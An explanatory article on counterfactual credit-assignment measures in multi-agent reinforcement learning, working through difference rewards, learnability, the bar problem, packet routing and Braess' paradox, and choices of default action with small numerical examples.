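# Counterfactual contribution measures in multi-agent reinforcement learning

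## Background: several learners, one result

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. The agents may control traffic lights or a fleet of robots, or they may be language models that divide up a task. Often only the group's overall result can be measured. A counterfactual contribution measure assesses each agent's part in that result by comparing it with what would have happened had that agent been absent. The best-known example, the difference reward, is the group's result with the agent minus the group's result without it.

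### One learner

An agent is whatever makes the decisions. At each step the environment is in some state, a description of everything that matters for what comes next. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each available action in every state. The agent learns by changing its policy so that actions that tend to bring high reward become more likely.

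Most tasks take many steps, so the agent aims for a high return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run (an "episode"). Later rewards usually count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy. An action-value function, usually written Q(s, a), gives the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The agent usually has to estimate both functions from experience.

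When a single agent's only reward is a win at the end of a long game, it is hard to tell which of its forty moves earned the win. This is the credit assignment problem, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. With several agents, credit has to be assigned across agents as well as over time.

### Several learners and three rovers

When n agents share an environment, each has its own policy and picks its own action, but the environment responds to the combination of their actions, called the joint action. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) write the group's reward as R(s, a), where s is the state and a is the joint action. This expression does not separate one agent's contribution from another's.

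A single learner could pick every agent's action at once, but the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents with three options each have 27 joint actions, and ten have 59,049. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) argue for giving each part of a large system its own learner because the space of policies for the whole system is too big to search. With separate learners, however, an action that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one because a teammate has changed its policy.

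Wolpert and Tumer, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, had in mind systems such as fleets of planetary exploration vehicles, with the quality of the scientific data as the group's score. In 2004 Agogino and Tumer turned the idea into a standard test problem. As *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes it, rovers search a plain for points of interest, some of which count only if several rovers observe them together, and the team receives its reward only when the episode ends.

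A much smaller version is enough to compare contribution measures by hand. There are three rovers and three sites:

| Site | Worth |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 6 |
| C | 4 |

Each rover picks one site, all at the same moment, and then the episode ends. The global reward G, the group's single score, is the sum of the values of all sites with at least one rover. Each site counts only once, even if several rovers go there. Suppose rovers 1 and 2 go to A and rover 3 goes to B. Then G is 10 + 6 = 16. If rover 2 moves to C while the others stay put, all three sites count and G is 20, the maximum.

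### Shared, local and private rewards

The simplest choice is for rover 2 to learn from a shared reward, where every rover receives G, so each gets 16. The great advantage of this is that a rover that raises its own reward also raises the group's, because the two are the same number.

The most obvious alternative is a local reward, which Bagnell and Ng's *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* defines as a function of the agent's own state and action only. A rover's local reward could be the worth of the site where it stands. Rover 2 then receives 10 at A and would receive 4 at C, so it stays at A, even though moving to C would raise G from 16 to 20. Splitting each site's worth among the rovers present doesn't fix this, because rover 2 would get 5 at A and still only 4 at C.

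Both are special cases of a private reward, which is whatever number the designer chooses to give a particular agent. Wolpert and Tumer stress how much freedom the designer has in choosing it. A regulator, by contrast, has to work around the motives companies already have.

A poorly chosen reward for each agent can badly hurt the group's result. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) simulates 168 agents that each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y·exp(−y/6) to the group, which peaks at six visitors and falls to almost zero when the bar is crowded. When the agents on a night split its worth equally, each one's share is exp(−y/6), which is always larger on a quieter night. The agents therefore spread themselves evenly, 24 to a night, and all seven nights are far too full. In a typical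 run, the group's average weekly score at week 2,000 was 3.25.

The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, giving up that night's reward. Agents with a difference reward had found this arrangement by then, scoring 13.05, while agents who all received the global reward had reached 6.01. The global reward also led to the best arrangement eventually, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long.

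### Why a shared reward teaches slowly

In the rover example, suppose all the rovers are now learning from G. Rover 2 tries C for the first time. In the same episode, rover 3, which is also exploring, switches from B to A. Site A yields 10, C yields 4 and B yields nothing, so G is 14. Rover 2 made the right move, but its reward fell from 16 to 14. It can still learn that C is the better choice, but only by trying both sites many times until the effects of the other rovers' exploration average out.

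Multi-agent credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent, or each of its actions, contributed to the group's result. Wolpert and Tumer describe this as a signal-to-noise problem, in which an agent's own effect on G is the signal and the other agents' effects are the noise, which grows with the group. The agents can't easily filter out this noise because, as *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) points out, a teammate's exploration looks much like chance events in the environment.

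Bagnell and Ng proved a lower bound on the number of trials a learner needs when it sees only the global reward G. Suppose each of n agents has two actions, and a coin toss for each agent decides which action gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. G is the fraction of agents that chose correctly, so each trial returns one of only n + 1 possible values. After m trials the learner has seen one of at most (n + 1)^m sequences of rewards, so it can end up with at most that many different policies. But there are 2ⁿ equally likely right answers, and any given policy comes close to only a tiny fraction of them. To do nearly as well as possible, the learner needs at least (0.32n + log ¼) / log(n + 1) trials, which is roughly proportional to n.

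Bagnell and Ng give the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, which they say would need on the order of 100,000 days. That figure leaves out the constant and the logarithm. With n = 100,000, the full formula gives a lower bound of about 2,800 days, or more than seven years. In the same problem, an agent that sees its own reward of 0 or 1 needs only one trial, because a reward of 0 means the other action is right. More generally, Bagnell and Ng show that with local rewards the number of trials need grow only as log n, provided each agent directly influences only a limited number of neighbours and the learner already has a way of visiting every local situation often enough.

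This is a worst case. The problem is often milder in real tasks and may be barely noticeable in small groups. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports training small language models on school mathematics problems, with a router that picks which model's answer counts. With three models, no training signal stood out. With nine models and a router that picked at random, the models learned more slowly from the shared reward than from an estimate of what removing a model would change. *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a gap in even smaller groups, where the shared reward lagged behind an individual one more clearly with four drones than with two.

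The best evidence against worrying too much about assigning individual credit comes from a larger system. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents, a "CEO" and as many as eight specialists, without estimating what any of them contributed. Everything the agents wrote received the same credit or blame. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. *Avalon-M1* also cites earlier work in which agents learning from the team reward alone, using a standard algorithm called PPO, matched methods built specially for credit assignment.

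So a shared reward can be enough. But Avalon-M1 is far from Bagnell and Ng's hard case in two ways. Its nine agents share one set of weights, so there is only one policy to learn. Its training also compares sixteen attempts at each task, in large batches, which averages out noise but uses a lot of experience. How much of that experience individual credit would have saved is a separate question. Kimi K2.5's developers were more cautious. According to Zarov and colleagues, they froze the model's sub-agents and trained only the agent that directs them, citing ambiguous credit as one reason.

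### Free-riding

Another weakness of a shared reward is that every agent receives it in full, including one that did nothing useful.

Economists and philosophers know a version of this as the free rider problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, it can arise when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others do, when a member loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and when one member's choice has little effect on what the others choose. Hume described the essentials in 1740, arguing that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbours can't because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

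If acting uses no resources and every agent receives G, no agent has a motive to hold back, because whatever raises G raises its own reward. Some learning agents still end up idle. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem and attribute it to each agent seeing only part of the environment. It can arise when one agent finds a useful policy early and a second, still experimenting, gets in its way. The shared reward drops, and the second agent learns that it does best by keeping still. When actions do use resources, such as fuel or computing time, agents also have the motive to hold back that economists describe.

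Free-riding also occurs in teams of language models, where a sub-agent contributes almost nothing but receives an equal share of the credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it among the recurring failures in training these teams.

### The run that did not happen

To tell whether a learner contributed to a result, we need a counterfactual, which is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, G was 16 in the rovers' episode, and one counterfactual is "If rover 2 had gone to C, G would have been 20."

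No one can observe both outcomes in the same run, because Rover 2's move to A ruled out the other one. Running the episode again doesn't fully solve this, since chance events may turn out differently and the other rovers may have learned something in between. The figure of 20 could be calculated only because the payment rule is written down. According to Castellini and colleagues, computing the missing outcome requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to the same state and play it forward with a different action. Where neither exists, the outcome has to be estimated.

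Bagnell and Ng's bound explains why this is unavoidable. It applies to any learner that receives only G, whatever its algorithm, so a faster method must use information from another source. To construct the missing outcome, Wolpert and colleagues remove an agent from the record. They call this operation "fictional" because the resulting history need not be one that the environment could have produced.

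*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that dividing a result equally among the agents seldom makes sense. Here, an equal split of the 16 would hide the fact that two rovers are at the same site and the third is on its own. In training, the contribution credited to each rover determines which behaviour is reinforced, and a good measure would nudge a rover towards C. Someone judging the team afterwards wants to know which rover to keep, repair or send elsewhere, and G alone can't show this because it is 16 for all three.

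## The difference reward: the result with the agent minus the result without it

The difference reward nudges rover 2 towards C by paying it only for what it adds to G. Wolpert and Tumer described this reward in 1999 and named it the "Wonderful Life Utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like had he never been born. Later authors mostly use the plainer name. Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems*, write it as

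D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where z is the record of what all the agents did and z₋ᵢ is the same record without agent i. The second half of the subtraction, G(z₋ᵢ), is the counterfactual term.

For the rovers, both halves follow from the payment rule. While rovers 1 and 2 are both at A, taking either one away leaves the other there. G stays at 16, so each of them gets 0. Without rover 3, nobody visits B and G drops to 10, so rover 3 gets 6. Then rover 2 moves to C:

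| | G | D for rover 1 | D for rover 2 | D for rover 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 2 at A | 16 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Rover 2 at C | 20 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Rover 2's reward rises by 4, the same as G. Under the local reward, the same move would have lowered its reward by 6. In the first row, both rovers receive zero even though together they bring in 10, which shows a weakness of the measure when agents are redundant.

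### Why raising D raises G

The proof takes two lines. The counterfactual term leaves agent i out, so its value is the same whatever agent i does. If agent i alone switches from action a to action a′, the term cancels:

D_i(a′) − D_i(a) = G(a′) − G(a)

A reward is aligned if an agent's change of action raises it exactly when that change raises G. Wolpert and Tumer call such a reward "factored". D more than meets this condition, because an agent's change of action raises or lowers D and G by the same amount. The proof requires the designer to remove everything that the agent's action affected, which is easy when every agent acts once and the episode ends. The proof also holds if a fixed default action replaces the missing agent, although the choice of default affects how fast the agents learn.

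The global reward G is also trivially aligned. Wolpert and Tumer prove that a reward is aligned exactly when, with the other agents' actions held fixed, it is an increasing function of G. A designer can therefore choose from a large family of aligned rewards, including G and D.

Private rewards can add up to G and still lead to a poor result. Wolpert and Tumer's example is rush-hour traffic. If each driver's reward is a quick trip and G is the sum of those rewards, then anything that helps every driver also raises G. But each driver chooses only its own route, and the road jams. The equal split among the bar's visitors fails in the same way, although the shares add up to each night's worth. Difference rewards often don't add up to G. The three rovers' rewards came to 6 when G was 16.

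Alignment is also limited to the case where one agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, and it doesn't prevent the others' rewards from changing. Rover 1's reward rose from 0 to 10 although rover 1 did nothing. A teammate's good move can just as easily lower an agent's reward.

### Stable is not the same as best

If the learners converge, they tend to converge to a Nash equilibrium, a joint action from which no agent can raise its own reward by changing its action alone. With aligned rewards, a change that can't raise the agent's reward can't raise G either, so no agent acting alone can improve the group's result at any equilibrium. Aligned rewards therefore rule out the tragedy of the commons, in which each agent gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off.

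Agents trained on the difference reward can still get stuck. Suppose the plain has a fourth site, worth 12, that counts only if two rovers visit it together. With one rover each at A, B and C, G is 20. A rover that goes to the new site alone earns nothing there and gives up 10, 6 or 4, so no rover has a reason to go. But if the rovers at B and C went together, G would rise to 10 + 12 = 22. The shared reward has the same problem because its equilibria are the same. The rovers would discover the improvement only if both happened to explore the new site at the same time during an episode.

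### Signal and noise

Since G and D lead to the same equilibria, the argument for D depends on how quickly agents can learn from it. When rover 2 first tried C, rover 3 happened to leave B for A in the same episode, and the shared reward fell from 16 to 14. Under D, rover 2's reward in that episode is 14 − 10 = 4, up from 0. Rover 3's mistake lowered both G and the counterfactual term by 6, so it cancels out of rover 2's reward.

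Wolpert and Tumer turn their comparison of signal and noise into a ratio they call learnability. It starts from what the agents actually did and measures how far agent i's reward moves when some of them change their actions at random:

learnability = (average change in reward when only agent i's action changes) / (average change in reward when only the others' actions change)

Opacity is the inverse of the learnability ratio, so the higher it is, the harder it is for an agent to make out its own effect. The alignment proof shows that the learnability ratio has the same numerator for D as for G, so any advantage must come from the denominator.

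In a group of three, that advantage is not guaranteed. Suppose rover 1 is at A, rover 2 is at C and rover 3 is at B, and every alternative action is equally likely. Rover 2's learnability is then about 0.38 under G and 1.2 under D. But if rovers 1 and 2 are both still at A, it is 0.6 under G and only 0.3 under D. At A, rover 2's difference reward is 0 if either of the other rovers is there and 10 if neither is. The subtraction removes only the effects of other agents that don't depend on agent i's own action, and with three rovers and three sites there are few of those.

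In a large system, a single agent has little influence on most of the other agents' effects. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a resident of Peoria, Illinois, whose behaviour has almost no bearing on how a resident of Los Angeles affects the American economy. If the Peoria resident's reward were GDP minus GDP without that resident, nearly everything that happens in Los Angeles would cancel. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, therefore claim the advantage only for "many circumstances, especially in large problems".

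A reward that depended only on the agent's own action would have no noise, but in general it can't be aligned. Suppose two agents each choose a number, x and y, and G is the product xy. A larger x helps if y is positive and hurts if y is negative, so no function of x alone can always reward the right change in x. D stays aligned but is less learnable than such a reward, because it still depends on the other agents' actions.

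### The bar problem

The bar with seven nights, known as the bar problem, is the standard test of all this, and small enough to work by hand. A night with y visitors is worth y·exp(−y/c), where c is the ideal attendance, 6 in the earlier simulation. With c = 3, the figures for a single night are:

| Visitors | Worth of the night | D for each visitor | Equal share for each visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
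| 1 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 2 | 1.027 | 0.310 | 0.513 |
| 3 | 1.104 | 0.077 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 1.054 | −0.049 | 0.264 |
| 5 | 0.944 | −0.110 | 0.189 |

The third visitor adds about 0.077 to the total reward, and the fourth reduces it by about 0.049. An equal share of the total is still well above zero, so it doesn't show the fourth visitor that its visit lowers the total. Under D, all four visitors get −0.049 regardless of the order they arrived in, because removing any one of them would leave three.

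With 60 agents, the best arrangement puts three on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, for a weekly total of about 6.62. If each agent is rewarded with an equal share of its night's total, one of the 42 gets less than a millionth and would get 0.264 by joining a night with three visitors, so it moves, which lowers the weekly total. Its difference reward is about −0.00001 where it is and would be −0.049 after the move, so with this reward it stays, as the best arrangement requires.

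D also breaks up the even spread of 24 agents per night, where the equal split left the 168 agents stuck. An agent there has a difference reward of about −0.058 and would get about −0.052 on any other night, so it moves. That leaves one night with 23 visitors and another with 25, and the 23 now have about three times as strong an incentive to make the same move. The imbalance reinforces itself, so a sacrificed night can arise without anyone planning it.

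In the same case, with the 168 agents spread evenly, an agent's learnability is roughly 23 times higher under D than under G, by Wolpert and Tumer's learnability theorem. This is because six of the seven nights cancel out of the agent's reward under D, and on the night it attends, a newcomer changes both terms of the subtraction by nearly the same amount.

Wolpert and Tumer's *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains* (2001) tested 60 agents with c = 3. Each agent estimated its reward for every night, weighting recent weeks more heavily, and usually picked a night with a high estimate. Over 500 weeks, averaged across 100 runs, agents with the difference reward quickly reached a good score, though a version with another default action did better. Agents with the global reward "converged very poorly", even though their reward was aligned. Wolpert and Tumer then varied the number of agents,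 up to about 300. The global reward performed adequately in the smallest groups and steadily worse as the group grew, while the difference reward's performance declined much less.

In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer had 60 agents pick sets of one to six nights a week, and gave each kind of reward the amount of random exploration that suited it best. The global reward G still did poorly throughout, and its score fell further as the agents attended more nights, so bad tuning doesn't explain the gap. D also requires less information. When each agent picks a single night, D depends only on how many others came that night, while G requires the attendance on all seven.

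The bar problem favors the method in one respect. Its formula for G is known, so computing the counterfactual term takes one extra line of arithmetic. These experiments can't show how much of the advantage would remain if that term had to be estimated.

### Packets and roads

Wolpert and Tumer first tried the idea on internet traffic. A conventional router sends each packet along whatever path looks fastest. But packets slow one another down, so a path that is fast for one router's packets can delay other routers' packets. In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank defined G as the total delay, which they sought to minimize. They removed all the traffic bound for one destination at a time, and the routers handling that traffic shared the resulting reward. Each packet carried a running sum of the extra delay in its header, and the destination sent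 the total back to the routers the packet had passed through.

The experiments compared three methods on two small networks, with 50 runs at each of three traffic levels. Shortest-path routers that knew every load on the network did 12.5% worse than routers that knew the same loads and used the difference reward. A simple learner that had to estimate its difference reward from local observations closed about 36% of that gap. On the larger network under heavy traffic, the average delays were 6.94 for shortest-path routing, 6.82 for the learner and 6.35 for the difference reward with full knowledge.

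A striking case is Braess' paradox, in which adding a road makes every journey slower. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives an example with two routes between two towns. Each route has one stretch that jams easily, which takes each driver 10x units of time when x drivers use it, and one long stretch that takes 50 + x. The stretch that jams easily comes first on one route and last on the other. Six drivers split evenly, three to a route, so each journey takes 30 + 53 = 83 units.

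Then someone builds a link between the two midpoints that takes 10 + x to cross, which lets a driver use both jam-prone stretches and skip both long ones. A lone driver's trip now takes 31 instead of 61. But with six drivers, the traffic settles at two on each of the three paths, and every trip takes 92. No driver can do better by switching alone. For example, a driver who leaves the new link for an old route has a trip that takes 93.

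The difference reward changes that driver's decision. Its trip over the new link costs it 92 but adds 153 to the total for all six drivers, because it slows the others on both jam-prone stretches. An old route would cost it 93 but add only 125 to the total. A driver that considers only its own cost therefore stays on the link, while one with a difference reward switches to an old route and lowers the total by 28. Once the second driver also leaves the link and takes the other old route, each driver's cost is back to 83, and no driver can increase its difference reward by returning to the link.

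In simulations of this network with four units of traffic, the new link raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 under shortest-path routing, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 with a learner trained on difference rewards. With three units, the link lowered the learner's average cost from 66.7 to 64.5 but again raised the cost under shortest-path routing. Across all the networks tested, the average cost under shortest-path routing was up to 32% higher than the learner's.

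In these tests, however, an algorithm that knew every load and calculated the difference reward exactly made about half of the learner's routing decisions. Without that help, the learner only matched shortest-path routing on the Braess network and did worse than shortest-path routing on the largest network. The results are good evidence that the difference reward is the right objective for a router, but weaker evidence that a crude learner will learn to maximize it without help.

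### Beaches, lanes and aircraft

In 2016, Malialis and colleagues described difference rewards as the state of the art for congestion problems and tried to outperform them. Their first test was a version of the bar problem set on a beach. A hundred tourists share six sections, each with a capacity of six, and a tourist can move only one section at a time. The highest possible score is 11.04, reached when 70 tourists are in one section and six are in each of the others.

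The difference reward scored higher than both the local and the global reward. But it reached the best score only when episodes lasted at least 15 steps, even though crossing the beach takes only five. With 1,000 tourists on 20 sections, it again scored far higher than the other two but didn't reach the optimum.

Malialis and colleagues got better results in short episodes with a reward that isn't aligned with G. It sorts the sections into groups. A tourist on an uncrowded section receives that section's worth, and a tourist on an overcrowded one receives a penalty based on the whole group's attendance. Suppose a tourist can join an uncrowded section with four people or another with two. Joining the four earns it 2.17 and raises G by 0.12, while joining the two earns it only 1.82 but raises G by 0.39. Even so, with a good grouping, the tourists reached the best score in five steps. Malialis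 and colleagues credit the larger penalties, which keep agents from crowding the sections that are still pleasant. Under D, the rewards on a badly overcrowded section are so close to zero that agents learn little from them. Alignment guarantees that a change that raises an agent's reward also raises G, but the increase in reward may be too small for the agent to notice in the time available. The grouped reward, however, requires somebody to find a good grouping, partly by trial and error.

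The pattern was the same on a simulated road with 500 cars and nine lanes. The difference reward and the grouped reward both performed far better than the local and global rewards, but only the grouped reward reached the maximum. When accidents halved the capacity of two lanes partway through training, the performance of cars with difference rewards fell very little.

In the beach and road problems, each learner adds to the congestion, so the counterfactual term is easy to compute by reducing the count by one and applying the formula again. It was harder to compute in the air traffic problem that Tumer and Agogino studied in 2007, because the learning agents were not the aircraft competing for space, and removing an agent didn't simply remove one plane from the count. According to Malialis and colleagues, the counterfactual has to be estimated in such cases. They report that this has worked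 in several applications, but that the best way to do it was still an open research question.

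## What it means for an agent to be absent

For a tourist on the beach or a visitor to the bar, absence just means one person fewer. In most systems, "without the agent" could mean several things, and each gives a different counterfactual term. Suppose the rovers have found their best arrangement, with rover 1 at A, rover 2 at C and rover 3 at B, so that G is 20. Rover 1's contribution depends on what replaces its trip to A:

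| In place of rover 1's trip to A | Counterfactual term | D for rover 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| A default trip to B | 10 | 10 |
| A default trip to A | 20 | 0 |
| A random site, each equally likely | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| A site drawn from its own policy (80% A, 10% B, 10% C) | 18 | 2 |

The last two rows average G over the rover's possible destinations.

### Deleted, idle or replaced

Deleting an agent shows what the group gains from having it at all, while leaving it in place but idle shows what the group gains from its work. The two measures agree for the rovers, because a parked rover neither earns anything nor gets in the way. On a crowded road they can have opposite signs. Removing a car frees its space, so the car's contribution is negative by the first measure. It is positive by the second, because a car stopped in its lane would hold everyone up. *Adaptive Value Decomposition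 with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation* (2023) uses the idle measure, comparing an agent's action with a "lazy action" that can't lead to cooperation with anyone.

Replacing the agent with a standard controller shows whether the agent does better than that controller, which is what someone deciding on an upgrade needs to know. Replacing its action with a random one shows whether it does better than chance. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) also tests replacing the agent's action with that of a randomly chosen teammate. For rover 1, this gives the same result as deleting it, because a second rover at B or C adds nothing. The last row of the table compares the trip to A with what rover 1 usually does, and the difference is small because rover 1 usually goes to A.

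Rover 1's reward stays aligned in every row because no replacement depends on where it actually went. In the last row, this holds only while its policy stays fixed.

The counterfactual term can also leave out more than one agent's action without breaking alignment, as Wolpert (2003) proves in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*. If it leaves out both rovers 1 and 2, only B counts, and each of the two gets 20 − 6 = 14. However, less of the noise cancels when the term leaves out more agents. If it leaves out every agent, the term is a constant and the reward is exactly as noisy as G.

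Leaving teammates out of both terms of the subtraction is more dangerous. In the earlier episode, rovers 1 and 2 are at A and rover 3 is at B. If both terms leave out rover 1, rover 2 adds 10 at A and would add only 4 at C, so it stays at A, as it did under the local reward. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* makes the same distinction for language models. When the comparison deletes agents, it is guaranteed to give a valid training signal only if it compares the full team with the full team minus one. If it instead keeps those agents and resamples their answers from their policies, every such comparison is valid.

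### Subtracting the average

With so many aligned rewards available, a designer can pick the one that is easiest to learn from. Wolpert's answer is to subtract the average of G over the agent's own possible actions, holding everyone else's actions fixed:

AU_i = G(a_i, a₋ᵢ) − Σ p(a′) G(a′, a₋ᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the agent's action, a₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions, and p(a′) is the weight on each action a′ the agent might have taken. Wolpert calls this the Aristocrat Utility, since it compares the actual outcome with the average one. Using a fixed default action is the special case where one action has all the weight.

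The reason it works is easy to derive. Call the average M, and let C be any other counterfactual term the designer might subtract. Neither affects the signal, because both depend only on what the others did. They do affect the noise, which here means the variance that the others' actions cause in the agent's reward, averaged over the agent's own actions. Write the reward as

G − C = (G − M) + (M − C)

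Averaged over the agent's actions, the first bracket is zero whatever the others did. The two brackets are therefore uncorrelated on average, and their variances add:

noise = average variance of (G − M) + variance of (M − C)

The designer can't change the first part. The second part is the penalty for subtracting something other than the average, and it is zero when C = M.

If all three rovers choose their sites at random, the noise in one rover's reward is 17.9 under G, 12.5 when the counterfactual term deletes the rover, and 10.7 under the Aristocrat Utility. In such a small group, subtracting a sensible counterfactual provides most of the improvement, and choosing the best one adds a bit more.

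Wolpert's theorem covers only the choice of what to subtract from G, so some other function of G might do better. Concluding that better learnability improves group results also requires an assumption, roughly that changing the reward only shifts or rescales the range of rewards an agent sees. Wolpert warns that the Aristocrat Utility can do worse than the shared reward when this assumption is badly wrong.

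Averaging over an agent's possible actions also takes a lot of computation, because the designer has to list every action the agent might have taken and work out G for each. *Look Back* (2026) counts the reward evaluations needed per episode in a one-step task with K agents. Using one default action per agent takes 1 + K evaluations, while averaging over 20 actions takes 1 + 20K. With 60 agents, that is 61 evaluations against 1,201. Sometimes past experience can replace this calculation. In Wolpert's example of a tournament of two-player games, a player can estimate its average against an opponent from their earlier games.

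### Three default actions in the bar

Wolpert and Tumer's 2001 bar experiments also compared three default actions: attending no night, which truly removes the agent, attending every night, and the average action. For an agent that picks one night out of seven, the average action is one-seventh of a visit on each night. An agent that must pick exactly one night couldn't take any of these actions, but G can still be computed because its formula works for any attendance figure.

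The average action did best at every setting, ahead of true removal. The agents' rewards only had to teach them which night to choose, not measure what the group would lose without each agent, and the penalty term above is what matters for teaching that choice.

If an agent attends one night out of seven, its reward under true removal depends only on how many others came that night, so the reward contains noise from that night alone. If the default is instead to attend every night, the agent's own night cancels in the subtraction and the other six remain. The reward is then the negative of the total change an extra visitor would have made across the six nights the agent skipped.

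If attendance varies equally and independently from night to night, the second reward has six times the variance of the first. A seventh of a visit changes the worth of a night by about a seventh as much as a whole visit does, so subtracting the average action is close to subtracting M, and the variance is about 6/7 of that under true removal. For an agent that attends six nights, true removal instead has six times the variance of attending every night, and the average action again has 6/7 of the lower variance. Attendance isn't really independent, because each agent makes a fixed number of visits. This narrows the gaps between the three defaults but doesn't change their order.

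The best fixed default depends on what agents usually do. Someone who knows the problem well can guess it, but a bad guess is harmful. Using the average action as the default removes most of the guesswork if a fraction of an action makes sense. Fractional attendance at a bar does, but it isn't obvious how to value a third of a rover at each site.

### A reward that changes with the policy

A natural choice for the weights in the Aristocrat Utility is the agent's own policy. The reward then depends on the policy, which changes in response to the reward. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a self-consistency problem.

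Suppose rovers 2 and 3 are both at C. G is 14 if rover 1 goes to A, 10 if it goes to B and 4 if it goes to C. At first rover 1 picks each site equally often, so the average G is 9.33, and its reward is 4.67 at A, 0.67 at B and −5.33 at C. It therefore learns to prefer A. Once it goes to A 95% of the time and splits the rest equally between B and C, the average rises to 13.65 and the reward for going to A falls to 0.35.

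If a rover keeps a running estimate of the reward for each site, its estimate for A now sinks towards 0.35, while its estimate for B may still be the 0.67 it recorded early on. B then looks better than A, although its reward is 4 lower. When the rover tries B again, it gets −3.65 and corrects the estimate, but it has wasted time because of a change that had nothing to do with the sites or its teammates.

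According to Foerster and colleagues, this is why earlier work mostly used fixed default actions. Averaging over actions with fixed weights, such as equal probabilities, also avoids the problem, but it may poorly approximate the agent's behavior once the agent has learned. Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, can average over the current policy because it uses the average only as a baseline in a policy gradient, where its expected effect on the update is zero.

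### Teammates who stay put and teammates who re-plan

All the comparisons so far hold the other agents' actions fixed. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer consider this a crucial strength, because anyone with the record of what happened and the formula for G can compute the reward without working out how the system would have developed in the agent's absence.

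For the three rovers, the fixed comparison also correctly describes what would have happened in a single episode. The rovers choose at the same moment, so if rover 1 had broken down on its way to A, rovers 2 and 3 would still have gone to C and B.

If rover 1 had never left the workshop, however, the other two could have planned for its absence. They would do best by covering A and B, which gives 16, so the loss is only 4 rather than 10. With fixed teammates, the three rovers contribute 10, 4 and 6, and rover 1 contributes more than rover 2 only because it was at A while rover 2 was at C. With teammates that re-plan, each rover contributes 4, because any two rovers can cover the two best sites.

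Someone deciding how many rovers to send needs the re-planned figure, and some payment schemes for self-interested agents rely on it too. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds it into the definition of a group's value, which is what the group's members could achieve with the best policies for that group. Calculating this value requires finding those policies or learning to predict what they would achieve. A contribution is the difference between two such predictions, so the errors in both affect it. If the 20 and the 16 may each be off by 2, the contribution of 4 could be anything from 0 to 8.

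The re-planned comparison is aligned as a training reward but of little use here. Two rovers can score at most 16, regardless of what any rover did in the episode, so every rover's reward is G − 16, which is just as noisy as the shared reward.

Holding teammates' actions fixed gives a less believable picture of an agent's absence when agents react to one another during a run. Wolpert and colleagues also studied a problem in which some agents copy a leader. If the leader is deleted from the record, its followers' recorded actions stay the same, so they still copy an agent that isn't there. Wolpert and Tumer therefore say only that the result can "loosely" be viewed as what would have happened if the agent had never existed.

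### Agents that really disappear

In some tasks agents actually become absent, as when a robot runs out of battery or a character in a team game dies while its teammates play on. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) studied how this affects learning in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. In Dungeon Escape, one of their test games, one of five agents must run into a green dragon, which removes both from the game and leaves a key behind. If a teammate then carries the key to the door, the group gets a reward of 1. The agent that ran into the dragon is gone by then, so it never receives the reward. Cohen and colleagues call this problem "posthumous credit assignment".

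A removed agent is usually kept in an absorbing state, a placeholder in which its actions have no effect, until the whole group finishes. This lets it receive reward that the group earns after its removal. But the critic, the network that predicts future reward, has to learn to ignore agents in the placeholder state, and it needs an input for every agent that could ever be present. The placeholder must also differ from anything an active agent could observe. And because the team may succeed or fail after an agent is removed, the same placeholder can precede very different results.

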